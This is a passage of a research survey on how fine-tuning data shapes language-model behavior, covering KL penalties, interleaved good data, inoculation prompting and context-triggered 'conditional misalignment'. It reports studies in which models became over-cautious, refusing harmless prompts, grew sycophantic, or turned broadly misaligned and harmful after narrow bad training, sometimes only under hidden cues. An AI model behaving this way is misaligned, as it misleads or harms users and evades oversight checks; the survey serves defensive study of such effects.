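With 2,000 safety examples, 9% of the training data, the model became too cautious. It gave exaggerated safety responses to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Ordinary tests did not detect this. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was 77.2% without safety data and 77.1% with the 2,000 examples. Bianchi and colleagues suspect the model became too cautious because the training data had too few harmless requests that look dangerous.

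These runs added new examples each time, so the number of examples, their variety and their share of the data all rose together. The runs can't show whether 500 examples seen four times as often would have had the same effect as 2,000. Each run trained for at most four passes over its data.

*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studies a case closer to that of the developer with the corrections. Google's Flan-PaLM models could tell that a statement such as "1 + 1 = 956446" was wrong, but tended to agree with it if the user did. The researchers built training examples from public datasets. In each example, a user gives an opinion on a claim, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses a positive sentiment, and the assistant judges the claim on its merits.

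Some of the claims were true and others false, and the user agreed with some and disagreed with others, so the model couldn't do well by always siding with the user or always objecting. The researchers also dropped claims the model couldn't judge correctly when the user's opinion was left out, because an example can't teach a model to put the answer ahead of the opinion if it doesn't know the answer. A model with 62 billion parameters was almost always right on the addition test when trained with this filter, but behaved erratically without it.

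The training examples contained no arithmetic, so this is generalization, although the prompts had a similar format. Larger models also benefited, but the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, came to agree with every false sum. On opinion questions with no correct answer, the models repeated the user's view 5% to 10% less often.

The best share of new examples in the fine-tuning mixture depended on the test. For false sums, 16% was enough, and larger shares changed little until no ordinary instruction data remained. For questions of opinion, larger shares kept helping, and the biggest gains came above 66%. A developer who measured only the false sums would have added far too little data for the opinion questions.

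Training for longer did not have the same effect as raising the share. Most of the improvement on false sums came within 500 steps. Sycophancy on questions of opinion fell until about step 1,000, then rose slowly until the experiment ended at step 2,000. Wei and colleagues suggest that the examples are simple and quick to learn. The extra steps also included more ordinary instruction data, which may have contributed, since the same paper found that instruction tuning makes models more sycophantic.

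### What a weight leaves undecided

None of these experiments kept the examples fixed and changed only their loss weight or how many times the model saw them. Wei and colleagues' longer runs come closest, but they also trained longer on everything else. The claim that extra weight can't replace missing content is therefore an inference, based partly on how the loss works.

Suppose the developer's 100 corrections are all about geography. A model could fit them by learning to object to any false statement, or only to false statements about geography. Say the model gives an objection a probability of 0.9 where its rule requires one and 0.1 elsewhere. The table shows the total loss on the first word of the objections under each rule.

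| Corrections in the training set | Objects to any false statement | Objects only to false geography |
|---|---|---|
| 100 about geography | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| The same 100, each with a weight of 3 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| 100 about geography and 5 about dates | 11.1 | 22.0 |
| The same 105, each with a weight of 3 | 33.2 | 66.1 |

Tripling the weight or showing each correction three times raises both losses equally, so the objective still doesn't favor either rule. Five corrections about dates are enough to double the narrow rule's loss, and extra weight increases the pressure toward the general rule only once they are included.

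Over-refusal may arise in the same way. Most examples of refusals fit both a rule of refusing every request that mentions killing and a rule of refusing requests that could hurt someone. Adding an example that answers a harmless question about killing weeds can separate the two rules, but giving the refusals more weight can't.

In real training, a model has to learn a rule rather than choose between two finished ones, and what it learned before affects which rule it learns first. Even narrow data can therefore sometimes instill a behavior that generalizes. A weight can also affect how strongly the model adopts the rule. Repeating a smaller set of examples can work better than training on a more varied set, as it did in SFT on long mathematics solutions. A developer could check whether the same is true of corrections by training one model on the 100 corrections three times and another on 300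 different ones, then testing both on subjects that neither set covers.

For the 300 dialogues, the evidence favors correcting mistakes about dates, drug doses and code, in questions as well as instructions, and explaining why each mistake matters. In some of the dialogues, the user should say something surprising but true, such as that Canberra is the capital even though it is smaller than Sydney, and the assistant should agree.

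## Can added data or a penalty keep a narrow lesson narrow?

Added data and a penalty can each keep a narrow lesson narrow, as long as they act on prompts outside the narrow task. A penalty computed only on the task's examples tends to weaken the lesson along with its side effects. Researchers who tried both approaches disagree about which works better, largely because they applied them to different text and measured the results differently.

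### Bad medical advice as a test case

Emergent misalignment is a good test because what the model should learn is clearly separate from what it should not. Researchers fine-tune a model on, say, subtly wrong medical advice, then measure how often it gives bad medical advice (the narrow rate) and how often it gives harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world (the general rate). The bad medical advice stands in for any behavior that a developer wants in one setting and nowhere else.

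The effect is easy to produce. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes it in three model families and in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. It appears even when training changes only a rank-1 LoRA adapter, a very small set of extra parameters attached to a frozen model.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, tried to teach a model to give bad medical advice without making it misaligned on other subjects. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not confine the misalignment to medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. General misalignment disappeared at one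 bad example to twelve good ones, but at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

A KL penalty did separate bad medical advice from general misalignment. For each medical example, the researchers had GPT-4o write a parallel question in another field, such as finance, with a good and a bad answer. They trained on the undiluted medical data and penalized the model whenever its predictions on these parallel questions and answers moved away from the original model's. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

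The penalty had to be strong to prevent general misalignment. Some models trained with a weaker penalty also seemed to have none, but they had learned it too weakly for it to show. It appeared when the researchers scaled up the adapter's parameters.

### Why the broad lesson comes more easily

Soligo's team compared the broad and narrow solutions to find out why ordinary training tends to produce the broad one. The broad solution reached a lower loss on the medical examples with a smaller change to the parameters. Its loss also rose more slowly when the researchers added random noise to that change. When they continued training a narrow model without the penalty, it became broadly misaligned.

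One possible reason that a model which misbehaves everywhere fits medical data better than one which misbehaves only on medical questions is that the narrow model must also distinguish medical questions from others. If the broad model gives every bad answer in the training set a probability of 0.9, its loss is 0.105. The narrow model might give the bad answer a probability of 0.95 on 95 questions out of 100, but only 0.05 on the other five because it misclassifies them, for example by treating a question about jaw pain as dental. Its average probability would be slightly higher, at 0.905, but its average loss would be 0.199, because the logarithm makes the loss very large on the few confident misses.

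Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they did not test whether the measures can predict how a model will generalize. In a later paper, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried different learning schedules to look for a narrower solution. They found no strong runs that were better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss, which fits the idea that the broad solution is hard to avoid.

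Soligo's team found that models fine-tuned on different bad datasets shift their internal activity in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this for medical and financial advice, with an average similarity of 0.77 in one model, but found a similarity of −0.04 between medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. So there may be several broad solutions, and a defense built around one of them may not work for another dataset.

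### Three hundred good examples

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, asked what a developer can do with very little good data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on harmful medical advice and limited themselves to about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. They tried several ways of using these examples, including mixing them into the training set, upweighting their loss, and computing a KL penalty on them.

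Plain mixing failed and even made the model slightly less aligned on general questions. Upweighting improved general alignment, but the model then learned the medical task less well. The KL penalty gave a better tradeoff, as did DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers, but no method eliminated the tradeoff entirely.

The good examples may have been part of the problem. They came from a preference dataset, and some of the preferred answers were good only compared with the worse answers they were paired with. A more varied set of safety examples worked better in the mixture.

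The second experiment resembles the problem of the developer with 100 corrections. Azarbal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation, and the proposed answer was always right. The model got better at mathematics but also began to confirm wrong answers, even about capital cities and medicine. To correct this, the researchers added examples in which the assistant rejects a false claim about a capital city.

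The KL penalty again looked promising, as did a penalty on changes in the model's internal representations. Gradient projection, which removes the component of each task update that lies along the gradient of the good examples, gave the best tradeoff. Results varied a lot across the six runs per method, so this ranking is uncertain.

The subject of the corrections mattered more clearly. When the researchers compared several subjects, only corrections of wrong divisors stopped the model from confirming wrong divisors. Corrections about Sydney and Canberra may therefore protect the model against sycophancy about geography and little else, even if the developer uses the best method to apply them.

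The researchers saw a similar pattern in a toy problem. They trained a model to name a color from a point's position and a trigger word, then reversed the colors for words about positive emotions. Accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding 20 examples with a single word from another category usually repaired the answers for that word and little else. With five words from one category, the repair began to spread to other categories, but words about negative emotions, which are close in meaning to the reversed ones, remained the hardest to recover.

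### Examples chosen by their loss

Kaczér and colleagues reached a more favorable verdict on added data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of bad advice or insecure code and interleaved general instructions with good answers, amounting to 5% of the original set, or 270 examples. In one version they picked these at random. In another, they picked the ones that best distinguish an aligned model from misaligned ones, using the score

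$$s = \frac{\bar{L}_{\mathrm{mis}} - L_{\mathrm{aligned}}}{L_{\mathrm{aligned}} + \varepsilon}$$

Here L is the average loss per token of an example's answer, the bar marks an average over several misaligned models, and ε is a small constant that keeps very low losses from dominating the ranking. An answer with a loss of 1.0 under the aligned model and 1.5 under the misaligned ones scores about 0.5. Moving toward general misalignment would raise the loss on such an answer, so training on it counteracts that shift. The misaligned models were trained on subjects other than the one being tested, because a provider would not know in advance what a customer's data contains.

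Many top-scoring answers were refusals, and training on them made the model answer ordinary questions incoherently, so the final version drops refusals. The table gives the results for bad legal advice. An answer counts as misaligned if a judge model rates its alignment below 30 out of 100 and its coherence above 50.

| Defense | General misalignment | Bad legal advice | Incoherent general answers |
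|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| KL penalty | 2.2% | 8.7% | 2.3% |
| Random good examples | 2.3% | 21.2% | 20.0% |
| Selected good examples | 0.8% | 21.7% | 15.0% |

The penalty and the random examples reduced general misalignment equally. The penalty had a clear advantage only in coherence, and it also removed more than half of the narrow lesson, whereas the selected examples left the lesson almost intact.

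Adjusting the strength of the penalty did not help with legal advice. At a strength of 0.03, general misalignment was still 18.4% and the narrow rate was 19.6%. At 0.3, both were below 1%. Insecure code was an exception, because a strength of 0.03 cut general misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% and barely changed the rate of insecure code, which went from 51.6% to 50.2%.

The penalty also blocked some harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues made up arithmetic problems with redefined operators. In one set, plus and times trade places, so 4 + 2 equals 8. The model solved 30.0% of these problems after ordinary fine-tuning, 36.1% after fine-tuning with selected examples, and none after fine-tuning with the KL penalty. The penalty did not hurt performance on questions about texts in Faroese, a language the model hardly knew. The model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% with ordinary fine-tuning.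 The results may differ because the original model is nearly certain that 4 + 2 is 6, while it can copy the answers to the Faroese questions from the passage.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found a similar tradeoff when a model learned from a malicious model's outputs. Strengthening a KL penalty cut misaligned answers from 29.6% to 3.6%, but accuracy on the intended task fell by 12.3 percentage points. A narrower penalty, which applies only when the model's activity drifts too far along one monitored direction, cut the rate to 6.5% without reducing accuracy. *BLOCK-EM* similarly constrains a small set of internal features that control the misaligned behavior, and it cut emergent misalignment by up to 95% without hurting the target task. Both narrower methods require finding the right direction or features first, and Li's results on insecure code suggest that these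 may vary with the data.

### When a penalty is data

For one direction of the KL divergence, a penalty and added data are the same thing. Take an extra prompt x, outside the narrow task, and let π_ref be the original model and π_θ the model in training. The forward KL divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$$

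The first expectation doesn't depend on θ, so it has no effect on training. The second, with its minus sign, is the ordinary SFT loss on answers that the original model wrote. A forward penalty of strength λ therefore has the same gradient as adding the original model's answers to the training set with a loss weight of λ. If the developer averages the loss over examples, interleaving 1,080 such answers with 5,400 narrow examples is equivalent to a penalty of strength 0.2.

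The penalty and the sampled answers are equivalent on average, but the penalty is less noisy. Suppose the original model answers a question about a headache with "rest" 70% of the time and "water" 30% of the time. A penalty uses both probabilities at once, while a sampled answer contains only one of the two words. While the model in training still matches the original, the penalty's gradient is exactly zero. The gradients of sampled answers are zero only on average, and a very large λ would multiply their noise. A developer can therefore apply a penalty at strengths that no practical mixture could match.

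Answers that don't come from the model itself have a different effect. If the answer in the added example is "rest", training pushes the model toward answering "rest" 100% of the time, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. Upweighting the example strengthens that push, whereas strengthening the penalty keeps the model closer to 70%. The good answers in Azarbal's experiment came from another source, and one of the researchers suggested this as the likely reason that mixing and the penalty gave such different results.

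Researchers often compute the penalty on fixed texts, comparing the trained model's predictions with the original model's at each token. The text serves only as context, and the original model's probabilities are the targets. Soligo's team could therefore include bad financial advice in the penalty without teaching the model to give it, whereas the same text in a data mixture would have taught the model to do so.

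The reverse KL divergence swaps the two models:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$$

The answers now come from the model in training and change as it changes, so no fixed dataset can replace this penalty. RLHF uses this direction. The penalty is also much stronger for behavior that the original model almost never showed. In the table, the model in training gives a bad answer 40% of the time.

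| Original model's rate of the bad answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.2 |
| 0.01% | 0.51 | 3.0 |
| 0.0001% | 0.51 | 4.9 |

The forward penalty measures how much probability the good answer has lost, which is about the same in every row. The reverse penalty also depends on how unlikely the bad answer was under the original model.

### Where the studies part ways

The three studies computed their penalties on different text, as the table shows, and this explains much of the disagreement.

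| | Soligo and colleagues | Azarbal and colleagues | Kaczér and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty computed on | Good and bad advice in other fields | About 300 good examples | The bad-advice training data |
| Data added to the mixture | Good advice in other fields | The same 300 examples | 270 general instructions, random or selected |
| Better result | Penalty | Penalty (or DPO) | Selected data |

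A penalty on other prompts does not interfere with learning the narrow task. Kaczér and colleagues applied their penalty to the same tokens as the training loss, where the two opposed each other, so the penalty could be expected to weaken the narrow lesson. It could limit general misalignment only indirectly, by limiting the lesson that caused it.

The penalty's direction probably mattered as well. With a forward penalty of strength 0.1 on the training data, averaged the same way as the loss, the best prediction would still give the training answer a probability of at least 1/1.1, or about 91%. A penalty that weak could hardly have reduced the arithmetic score to zero, so the penalty used was probably a reverse one or one on a larger scale than the loss.

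Another of their experiments, which is closer to what Soligo and Azarbal did, interleaved the original model's own answers to the general instructions. By the derivation above, this approximates a forward penalty on outside prompts. The table gives the results for legal advice with the larger Qwen2.5-32B.

| Defense | General misalignment | Bad legal advice | Incoherent general answers |
|---|---|---|---|
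| None | 40.8% | 31.3% | 9.2% |
| KL penalty on the training data | 5.8% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| 5% random examples | 3.2% | 28.4% | 7.6% |
| 5% selected examples | 4.0% | 27.2% | 6.6% |
| 5% answers from the original model | 3.8% | 29.6% | 1.7% |
| 20% answers from the original model | 0.2% | 25.3% | 0.4% |

The method in the last row matches the penalty's coherence and keeps most of the narrow lesson. Selected examples did no better than random ones in this comparison, although they did better on medical advice at this size and on legal advice once the researchers added 20%. Each figure comes from a single run, so gaps of a percentage point mean little.

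Mixing failed for Soligo's team, who needed twelve good examples for every bad one, while Kaczér's team got most of the benefit from one good example for every twenty bad ones. The location of the penalty doesn't explain this difference. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* studied it directly on Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and found that no single property of the added data explains it either. The kind of data can still matter. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), interleaving self-report examples in the training of GPT-4.1 worked better than interleaving the same amount of ordinary harmless data.

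That paper identified a region of the model's internal activity that predicts whether a set of examples will reduce emergent misalignment. Rewriting harmless examples to fall inside this region substantially reduced the misalignment at both sizes. However, the paper traced much of the disagreement to the test questions.

### Short questions and strict judges

Most of these studies rely on the same eight very short, open-ended questions, such as what to do about boredom or how to make a quick buck. According to *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?*, lengthening the test prompts substantially changes how much misalignment the benchmark shows, so a defense can look better or worse for reasons unrelated to its quality.

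Results by Li and colleagues suggest why a handful of questions is a poor sample. They ran 822 prompts from real chatbot users through each original model and measured how far the model's internal activity on each prompt was from its average activity on the bad training data. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The original models showed almost no correlation. The measured rate of harmful answers therefore depends on how close the chosen questions are to the training data, and that closeness can differ between two datasets that do equal damage.

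Format is part of that distance. Li's team rewrote bad advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content. The code versions caused about half as much misalignment on the usual chat questions. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that misalignment spreads more readily to prompts with the same task, such as tutoring or summarizing, than to prompts on the same topic. A model that has learned to give bad medical advice is thus more likely to give bad financial advice than to write bad medical summaries. A developer who tests only other topics would therefore see more misalignment than one who tests only other tasks. The extra prompts for Soligo's penalty were advice in other fields, where misalignment should spread most according to this result.

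The results also depend on the cutoff for misalignment. Azarbal's team counted any answer with an alignment score under 80 as misaligned, because the original model never scored lower, whereas Kaczér's team set the cutoff at 30. An answer that scored 60 would therefore count as misaligned in the first study but not in the second.

Two papers from the same group show how much such choices can change the results. In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same legal dataset as the earlier paper, but they used a different judge and slightly different training settings, and excluded incoherent answers from their rates. They found bad legal advice in 94.1% of answers, compared with 22.7% in the earlier paper. The conclusion about random interleaving still held. Over three runs, adding 20% of general examples cut general misalignment from 37.7%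 to 2.9% and left the rate of bad legal advice at 94.1%, though much of the misalignment returned when a prompt mentioned a legal situation.

A low overall rate of misbehavior can also hide a large shift in one behavior. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight behaviors separately and finds that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in markedly different ways. Ranking defenses by overall rate can therefore mislead, since a penalty and added examples may suppress different behaviors.

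### Which bad examples do the damage?

Instead of adding good examples, a developer could try to remove the bad ones that spread the most. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested whether such examples exist. They estimated each example's influence, which is the effect that a slightly larger loss weight on it would have on general misalignment:

$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_m} = -\nabla\phi^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_m$$

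φ measures the misaligned behavior, w_m is the weight of example m, ℓ_m is its loss, and H describes how the total loss curves around the trained model. Roughly, an example has a large influence if lowering its loss moves the parameters in the same direction as making the model more misaligned.

They checked the estimates by retraining OLMo 3 7B on bad career advice with some of the examples removed. Each setting had 12 runs.

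| Examples removed | General misalignment |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |

Removing a fifth of the bad advice can thus make a model more misaligned, if the developer removes the wrong examples. The effect varies even more between small subsets, since training on one selected 5% of the data gave a misalignment rate of about 20% and training on another gave up to 60%, higher than the rate from the full dataset.

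Filtering is still a weak defense here, because even the least influential examples misalign a model when it trains on enough of them. These examples seem harmless partly because models learn less from them in general. A model trained on only the least influential 20% gave bad career advice in just under 80% of cases, instead of about 95%.

The influential examples are also hard to recognize by reading them. They tend to be more overconfident and more plainly wrong, but these traits predicted the outcome less well than the influence estimates did. An example's length and its loss were poor predictors. The ranking depends on the model, so a provider would have to repeat the analysis for each model it offers. For career advice, the rankings for some pairs of models were negatively correlated, while those from two runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85.

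Length did matter for good examples. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to undo the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the second round did misalign the model, so its apparent resistance had come largely from the length of the safe answers rather than their content.

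Longer answers also carry more weight in an interleaved training set if the developer averages the loss over tokens. When 270 good answers are three times as long as the 5,400 bad ones, they carry 13% of the weight instead of 4.8%.

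## Does a behavior diluted with good data come back?

A behavior diluted with good data can come back when a prompt resembles the bad training examples. Tests on unrelated prompts miss this, so a model can look repaired when it isn't. Adding more general good data helps only partly, while adding good answers in the same context as the bad ones works much better.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studies this question in models with emergent misalignment. The title refers to bad behavior that appears only when a prompt contains cues from the training context.

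### Insecure code among ordinary conversations

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful, harmless conversations. They then asked the usual eight open-ended questions, which were unrelated to code, with and without a system prompt that made the exchange look like a coding task.

| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, with the coding cue |
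|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

For GPT-4o, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered the cued rate by only about a tenth. Some misalignment remained even at 5%. The cue alone doesn't explain the misaligned answers, because the original GPT-4o gave none under it. Other reminders of programming, such as a note that the user is a programmer, also raised the rate of misaligned answers. On some individual questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code.

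Code looks very different from conversation, which might make it easy for a model to keep the two apart. Dubiński and colleagues therefore also built a dataset in which the good and bad examples were all recipes. The fish and seafood recipes contained a poisonous ingredient, and the others were safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the questions mentioned fishing or the sea, some answers were misaligned, including 8.7% of the replies to a user who was bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of those to a user who wanted quick money in the maritime industry. GPT-4.1 kept the two contexts apart less well and also gave misaligned answers to some of the standard questions.

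Training on good data afterwards worked better than mixing it in. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 good conversations. The rate of misaligned answers under the coding cue fell to 0.41%, far below the 22.3% left by the mixture with 20% insecure code. The remaining rate was still about ten times the rate without the cue, and most of the misaligned answers were to two of the eight questions. Later training can evidently weaken a behavior without including the context that triggers it, much as harmless fine-tuning can erase other trained behaviors.

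### The missing combination

Mai and Kaczér explain conditional misalignment as a spurious correlation. A prompt has a context, such as a conversation about code, and a request, such as writing a function or suggesting something to do. The mixture of insecure code and conversations fills only two of four possible cells:

| | Bad answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coding context | Insecure code | No examples |
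| Any other context | No examples | Ordinary conversations |

The model can fit this data by writing insecure code when asked for code and behaving well otherwise. It can also fit the data by behaving badly whenever the context involves code. The two rules produce different behavior only when a prompt combines a coding context with an unrelated request, and the training set has no such prompts.

A cell with n examples, each with weight w, and an average loss of ℓ adds w·n·ℓ to the total loss. An empty cell adds zero at any weight, and duplicating examples doesn't help because it has none.

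As with the corrections about geography, extra weight favors the intended rule only once the two rules give different answers on some examples. Suppose the training domain's context contains 5,400 bad answers and 540 good ones, and one token decides whether each answer is good or bad. A model that uses only the context does best by giving a bad answer a probability of 91%, for a total loss of about 1,810, while a model that uses the request can reach zero. Tripling the weight of the 540 good answers raises the first model's loss to about 3,790.

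General good data can still reduce how often the behavior appears when the cue is present, because it makes good behavior more common overall, but abandoning the context-based rule would not lower the training loss.

### Copies with and without a context

Mai and Kaczér tested this explanation with a method called ContextLift. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of bad security, legal or medical advice mixed with 1,080 general requests with good answers. For ContextLift, they replaced half of the general examples with copies of the other half. Each copy kept the request and its good answer but added a sentence from a random fine-tuning prompt, usually before the request. For example, a copy might mention a recent data breach at the user's company and then ask for the name of an actor.

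A simple text rule finds these sentences by taking whatever comes before the first request in a prompt. Nobody has to name the domain, label the bad examples or generate new text. As a control, the researchers also copied 540 good examples without adding a sentence, so the model saw each one twice.

The table shows how often the model gave misaligned answers to general questions that followed a sentence about the fine-tuning domain.

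| Good data added | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| 1,080 general examples | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| 540 general examples, each shown twice | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| 540 general examples and copies with an everyday context | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| 540 general examples and copies with a fine-tuning context | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Duplicates did no better than the 1,080 different examples, but adding a sentence made a large difference at the same number of training steps. With ContextLift, the model still gave bad advice on 93% to 99% of requests in the fine-tuning domain, about as often as with general examples alone.

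The everyday contexts complicate the two-by-two explanation. These sentences came from ordinary chats, so they did not put good answers in a security, legal or medical context. They still produced about three-quarters of the improvement over plain duplicates. The general examples may, more broadly, have lacked prompts in which the user describes a situation before making a request. Matching the domain brought a further gain.

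Much of the remaining misalignment was probably the narrow behavior the model was trained on. In most of these misaligned answers, the model responded to the added sentence instead of the question. For example, when a user mentioned a divorce and then complained about a husband, the model gave bad legal advice about hiding assets.

ContextLift also worked when the bad advice was a minority of the data. When 600 bad examples were mixed with 5,400 good conversations, cued rates in the three domains were still 7.5%, 13.9% and 18.3% after adding general examples. ContextLift lowered them to 2.0%, 2.1% and 4.1%.

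These results come from one 7-billion-parameter model, one rate of added data and one judge model. Mai and Kaczér did not compare ContextLift with methods that change the training objective, so a KL penalty on prompts with the right context might work as well. Insecure code hardly misaligned this model, so they could not properly test the coding cues that affected GPT-4o. ContextLift also can't cover a cue that never appears in the fine-tuning prompts, such as an unusual output format.

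### Good answers in the right domain

A related effect occurs even when all the training examples are good. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on 1,000 examples that included sound advice to researchers to keep and share their data. The models then began to recommend keeping and sharing sensitive data from app users. The share of misaligned answers to privacy questions rose from at most 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2%.

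Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably reduce the problem, but fifty good answers about user privacy brought its rate back to that of the original models. To choose those answers, the developer has to know that privacy is the affected subject, and the models' results on general alignment tests gave little sign of it.

*Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) found that replacing the harmful answers in selected training examples with good ones reduced emergent misalignment more than deleting the examples. When the model was already misaligned, a short round of training on corrected answers worked better than an equally long round on general data. Corrected answers to other medical prompts worked about as well as corrected answers to the original ones, so reducing the misalignment does not seem to require the exact prompts that caused it.

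Suppose 60 of the developer's 900 ordinary dialogues are about medicine, and in each one the assistant fails to correct a false statement, while all 100 corrections are about geography. The model could learn to correct false statements in general but not in medical conversations. Tripling the weight of the corrections would not show it what to do when a user describes a headache and then calls Sydney the capital of Australia. The developer could instead rewrite the 60 bad replies and put some of the geography corrections after a sentence about symptoms.

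### Instructions that request the bad behavior

Inoculation prompting changes the context of the bad examples instead of adding good ones. During training, the developer includes an instruction that requests the unwanted behavior, such as "give reckless advice", then leaves it out when people use the model. The developer hopes the model will link the behavior to the instruction and not to its own character.

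Inoculation often works when the prompt doesn't contain the inoculation instruction. Dubiński and colleagues tested it on a dataset that mixed 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography with about 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the trained models identified themselves as Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt used the same format as the biographical questions. With inoculation, seven of ten models did so in at most 1% of answers, and one was still clearly affected.

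Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%, well above the rate without inoculation. Some models also took on the persona when a prompt shared only a few words with the instruction, or even requested the opposite. A different inoculation instruction worked better, and only very similar prompts brought the persona back. In a separate test with insecure code, harmless system prompts calling for honesty triggered misalignment in inoculated models but not in the original model.

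The source of the training text matters too. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers that models had given under an inoculation instruction. With the instruction restored, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to general questions were misaligned after training on another model's text, and 11.6% after training on its own. Training on its own text also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including the written reasoning behind the wrong answers cut DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 6.3% to 3.1%, perhaps because the reasoning explained that the user wanted a wrong answer.

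Standard inoculation also leaves cells empty, because every training example carries the instruction and the model never sees how to behave without it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) filled this gap with a small set of clean examples. In their datasets, 95% of responses combined a wanted trait, such as technical vocabulary, with an unwanted one, such as reckless financial advice. The other 5% had only the wanted trait. They kept the inoculation instruction on the mixed examples and gave the clean ones various other prompts.

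The table shows how strongly the unwanted trait appeared under prompts that did not request it, on a scale from 0 to 100. The first two columns of scores come from training on the same examples equally often, with only the prompts on the clean examples changed. For the last column, the clean examples were repeated until they made up 25% of training.

| Unwanted trait | Instruction on every example | Varied prompts on clean examples | Varied prompts and repetition |
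|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 50.8 | 29.8 | 25.3 |
| All capitals | 31.4 | 9.8 | 5.2 |
| Poetic style | 19.8 | 24.4 | 14.1 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 61.7 | 41.8 | 31.6 |
| Reckless financial advice | 80.5 | 44.7 | 28.6 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 75.2 | 58.5 | 29.7 |

Changing the prompts alone helped with five of the six traits, and repetition then lowered all six scores. So repeating examples can help a lot once they show the right behavior in the right context. On average, repetition also helped somewhat when the clean examples kept the inoculation instruction, but less than when they had varied prompts. Raising the clean examples' share from 25% to 50% did not reduce the unwanted traits further.

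The clean set needs to be free of the unwanted trait. When 5% of its examples contained the trait unnoticed, the average score rose from 22.4 to 29.7. Mistakenly putting clean examples under the inoculation instruction did little harm, so a developer should leave doubtful examples out of the clean set.

The model can still produce the unwanted trait when a prompt requests it. To address this, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained inoculated models further in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They put the inoculation instruction back into the prompts and trained each model to give the answers it had given without the instruction. This supplied the missing examples of good answers to prompts containing the instruction. Misalignment under the instruction fell to nearly zero on average across three models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, and paraphrases of the instruction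 also triggered less misalignment.

Applying inoculation at an earlier stage does not avoid the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) linked bad behavior to an invented word during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. After later fine-tuning on risky advice, every tested cue that resembled the training instruction increased misalignment. Negating the instruction often failed to prevent the increase.

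### Safety training in chat and behavior with tools

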